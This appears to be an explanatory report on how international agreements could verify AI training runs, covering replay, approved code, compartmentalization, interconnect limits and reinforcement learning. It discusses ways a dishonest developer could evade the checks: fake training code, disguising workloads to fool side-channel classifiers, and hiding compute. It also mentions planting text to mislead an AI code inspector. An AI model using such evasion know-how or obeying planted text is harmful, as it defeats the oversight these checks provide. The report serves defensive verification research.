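A fully declared and permitted run can still produce a model that behaves dangerously. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on computation or on a test score may not capture the danger it is supposed to prevent.

### Who writes the program?

Under an agreement, the verifier has to examine the training program to judge whether it is acceptable, even though the prover wrote it and wants to keep it secret. This question doesn't arise in a marketplace, because the buyer writes the program.

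Some rules, such as limits on the number of operations, would be easy to check inside the replay room. That number can be calculated from the model's size and the number of tokens, and software can also count operations during the replay. Other rules take judgment. Cankaya lists several that governments might want, such as requiring models to reason in text people can read, or banning the use of AI for covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as training computation, would not be enough to stop secret development.

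Baker and colleagues also note that a dishonest prover could declare code that reproduces the right result without doing any real training. Comparing inputs and outputs wouldn't reveal this, so the verifier needs some control over the code.

The strictest solution is a list of approved programs. Both governments would sign each program, and the replay room would run only programs with both signatures. In Cankaya's design, a simple trusted device could check the signatures before passing the code to faster machines. But developers change their training code constantly, and they would have to wait for approval of every change. Somebody would also have to read the code to approve it, and developers regard much of it as a trade secret.

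A less restrictive option is to approve the form of a program and let the developer fill in the details. Baker and colleagues propose requiring training code to have the structure of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks:

new weights = old weights + u(g₁, g₂, ..., gₙ)

Here each g is a gradient, which measures how the error on one batch of data depends on each weight. The optimizer's rule, u, turns the gradients so far into an adjustment. Adam and most other common optimizers fit this form. The prover supplies one function that runs the model and measures its error, and another that computes u. The verifier's software connects the two functions and prevents them from exchanging anything else.

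This leaves much less code to inspect. The verifier can calculate the gradients with standard software, as Verde does when it derives the backward pass from the forward pass. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping u short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of Python, so a reviewer can read all of it. Most of the remaining risk is then in the function that runs the model.

Code in this form may be slower than the code the developer used. Baker and colleagues suggest that provers may have to submit both versions and show that their results are sufficiently similar. If the two versions round differently, the parties will again need an error margin, even if each version is perfectly reproducible.

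The verifier could also inspect the code. Mathematical proofs can establish that a program behaves in certain ways, but they usually require developers to write it in a restrictive style. An AI model could read the code instead. Cankaya describes a prototype by Hausenloy and Li that used Anthropic's model Claude to classify whether a chip was training a model or running one, based on readings such as the chip's power use and temperature. Another system limits what the AI inspector can leak by allowing it only four answers (true, false, unsure or error).

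An AI inspector can make mistakes, and a prover might plant text in its files to mislead the inspector. If the inspector often flags legitimate code, the parties will get used to dismissing its warnings, including the correct ones.

Training data needs similar checks. The verifier could compare its word frequencies with those of ordinary text, trace a random sample to its sources, or measure how well an existing model predicts the data. Baker et al. and Cankaya both suggest keeping the records so that inspectors can re-examine them with better tools. The prover would then have to evade tools that don't exist yet, although a discovery years later might come too late for other governments to respond.

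Cryptography might eventually remove the need to show anyone the program. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the developer commit to a private description of the run before it starts. The developer would then prove that it followed the description, and could also prove facts about the run, such as how much computation it took or that the data passed a filter. The proposal covers pre-training for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

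### Can software tell training from inference?

An agreement might restrict training but let data centers run finished models freely. The verifier would then want software to determine whether a program trains a model or runs one, but no software can do this correctly for every possible program.

For any program P, a second program can run P and then train a model, so that it trains a model only if P finishes. A program that could always tell whether another program trains a model would therefore also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so perfect sorting is impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

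The proof relies on programs that might run forever, and an agreement can ban those. Verde's operator graph is already restricted to a finite list of known operations with no open-ended loops. A graph like this always finishes, and a checker can trace every number from input to output. The checker could require the weights to come from a file with a known hash and forbid the program from saving any changes to them.

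Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, but that is tolerable if the developer has to rewrite whatever it rejects. Programmers already accept this from compilers, which reject some code that would have worked. Defining training is harder, because training and inference use mostly the same operators and someone may invent a training method that looks nothing like current ones.

A list of approved models avoids much of this problem. If a data center may run only certain weights with certain code, the verifier can compare hashes and get a definite answer. Cankaya points out that judgment is then needed only when somebody wants to add a model to the list.

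### What else did the chips do?

Even a perfect version of Verde would not detect a training run that a state never declared, because the dispute game would have no answers to compare and no commitments to check.

A marketplace has no reason to track what else a provider runs. A provider that finishes one customer's job and then runs another's has done nothing wrong, and the network's operators probably want it to sell its spare time. For a treaty partner, however, how the provider uses that spare time is the main concern.

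A large data center would need very little spare time to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 29,000 days, but a data center with 100,000 of them could do it in seven hours, or about 0.3% of its capacity over three months. Baker and colleagues had in mind larger violations that used thousands of chips for several months. At the same rate, 5,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations.

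Researchers have proposed three main ways of connecting declarations to what the hardware did. The first is the network tap. If the prover can show that its declared jobs account for all the traffic the taps hashed, it could have done little hidden work, because hidden work would have to bring in data and send out a model. Cankaya and colleagues leave deciding which jobs to allow and finding undeclared data centers to other methods.

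Memory checks test what the chips hold, using the same timed requests as the erasure test for replay machines. Here the requests are for data that the declared job should be using. If declared data fills the memory, there is no space for a secret model. Cankaya isn't aware of anyone who has shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's over a network.

Accounting compares the time the chips were active with the time the declared jobs should have taken:

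hours accounted for = declared operations / (chip's maximum operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a program achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so the verifier has to estimate it for each type of job. Suppose the verifier assumes 40%. A prover that secretly achieves 50% can finish its declared work in 80% of the time and use the remaining 20% for something else. An honest prover that achieves only 30% can account for only three quarters of its time, so it appears to be hiding work. A prover could also gain hidden time by overstating the amount of work in its declared jobs.

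Either error is far larger than the 0.3% that a forbidden run might need. This kind of accounting could rule out very large violations, but it couldn't enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on a big data center without taps or other sensors.

Electrical measurements might help verify some of what a correct replay leaves unproven. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares declared jobs with the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) presents a classifier that first decides whether a chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. The researchers also tried disguising training to evade the classifier, and measured how much the disguises slowed training. A disguise that evaded the classifier would still help the verifier if it made training much slower, because the prover would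 need more chips or more time.

None of these methods works on a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart would look for chips instead of buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can train a model together. Inspectors would count the existing chips, install cameras to check that they stayed in place, and track new ones from the factory. Cankaya leaves this problem out of the MIRI design and considers it more political than technical.

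### Limiting each piece of work

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues propose a way to rule out large training runs without reading anyone's code. They call a data center's work compartmentalized if it divides into small pieces that can each be reproduced separately. Each piece may use only a limited amount of input, output and computation, not counting a model the developer committed to in advance. Running a finished model fits this description because each answer depends only on the model and a short text, while training doesn't, since every step builds on all the earlier ones.

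The following calculation compares the two for a model with 70 billion weights. It assumes two bytes per token, 12 bytes per weight for a checkpoint, and 2.4 trillion tokens of training data, so the run would take about 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Piece of work | Input | Output | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering one request (100,000 tokens in total) | Up to 0.2 megabytes | Up to 0.2 megabytes | 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
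| One training step on 4 million tokens | 840 gigabytes | 840 gigabytes | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| The entire training run | 4.8 terabytes | 840 gigabytes | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Suppose the agreement allowed 10 megabytes of input, 10 megabytes of output and 10¹⁹ FLOP for each piece. Even a very long request would fit easily. A single training step would stay within the computation limit, but its starting checkpoint would be 84,000 times the input limit. If the prover declared the entire run as one piece, it wouldn't need a starting checkpoint, but the training text would be 480,000 times the input limit and the computation would be 100,000 times its limit.

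If only the prover trusts the hardware, replay alone can't show whether a result came from training or inference. The verifier can still check limits on size without seeing the contents. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center couldn't pass their tests while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to evade them.

The limits need to account for future training methods that use less data or smaller updates. They also need to suit legitimate users, and a limit that is generous for text might be far too low for video. The agreement would also have to restrict how often developers could register new weights under the exemption for committed models. If they could do so every few minutes, a training run could move its checkpoints through the exemption.

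Other proposals enforce a similar difference with cables. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. At 10 megabytes per second, a group could send a 100,000-token text in a fiftieth of a second. Conventional training exchanges gradients at every step, and sending a full set of 16-bit gradients for a model with 70 billion weights would take almost four hours. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments with AI chips to test whether such limits work in practice. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that doesn't need replay, in which the data center also sends each request to a randomly chosen group to make it harder for groups to cooperate on training.

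These methods are for data centers that aren't supposed to train large models. A permitted training run would fail the test for compartmentalization, because it is training. An agreement that allowed some training would therefore need separate facilities for it, where inspectors could use replay.

### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a set of tasks, a scoring program grades them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers, so the run alternates between inference (generating answers) and training (adjusting the weights) thousands of times.

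Because the model produces the data as it learns, the prover can't commit to that data before the run. It could instead commit to everything that determines the data:

- the tasks and the order in which the model attempts them
- the random seed for each answer
- the scoring program, including any AI model that acts as a judge
- the rule for choosing which answers to learn from

During the run, the developer would also have to record which version of the weights generated each answer, because developers often let the model keep generating answers while the optimizer prepares the next version. To replay a segment, the verifier would generate the answers again, grade them, and repeat the update. It might be able to check each finished answer in a single pass instead, as TOPLOC does, but an exact match would require identical rounding when the model generates a text and when it processes the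 finished text.

Many tasks also involve the outside world. If the model searches the web during training, the same search may return different pages a month later, so the prover would have to save every page and the verifier would have to replay the run from the saved copies. The verifier could check that the prover hadn't changed a copy by comparing it with a network tap's hash of the original page.

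The parties would also have to decide what counts toward a limit on training. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten answers of equal length for every one it trains on, about 77% of the computation is inference. Under a rule that counted only the updates, the developer could report less than a quarter of the computation it used.

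This weakens any agreement that restricts training but leaves inference alone. As *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, much of reinforcement learning is inference, so checks that permit only inference may do little to slow it. A list of approved models would help, because the weights change with every update and an unfinished model wouldn't be on the list. But the list would also block permitted reinforcement learning, unless developers could register each new version of the weights before using it to generate more answers.
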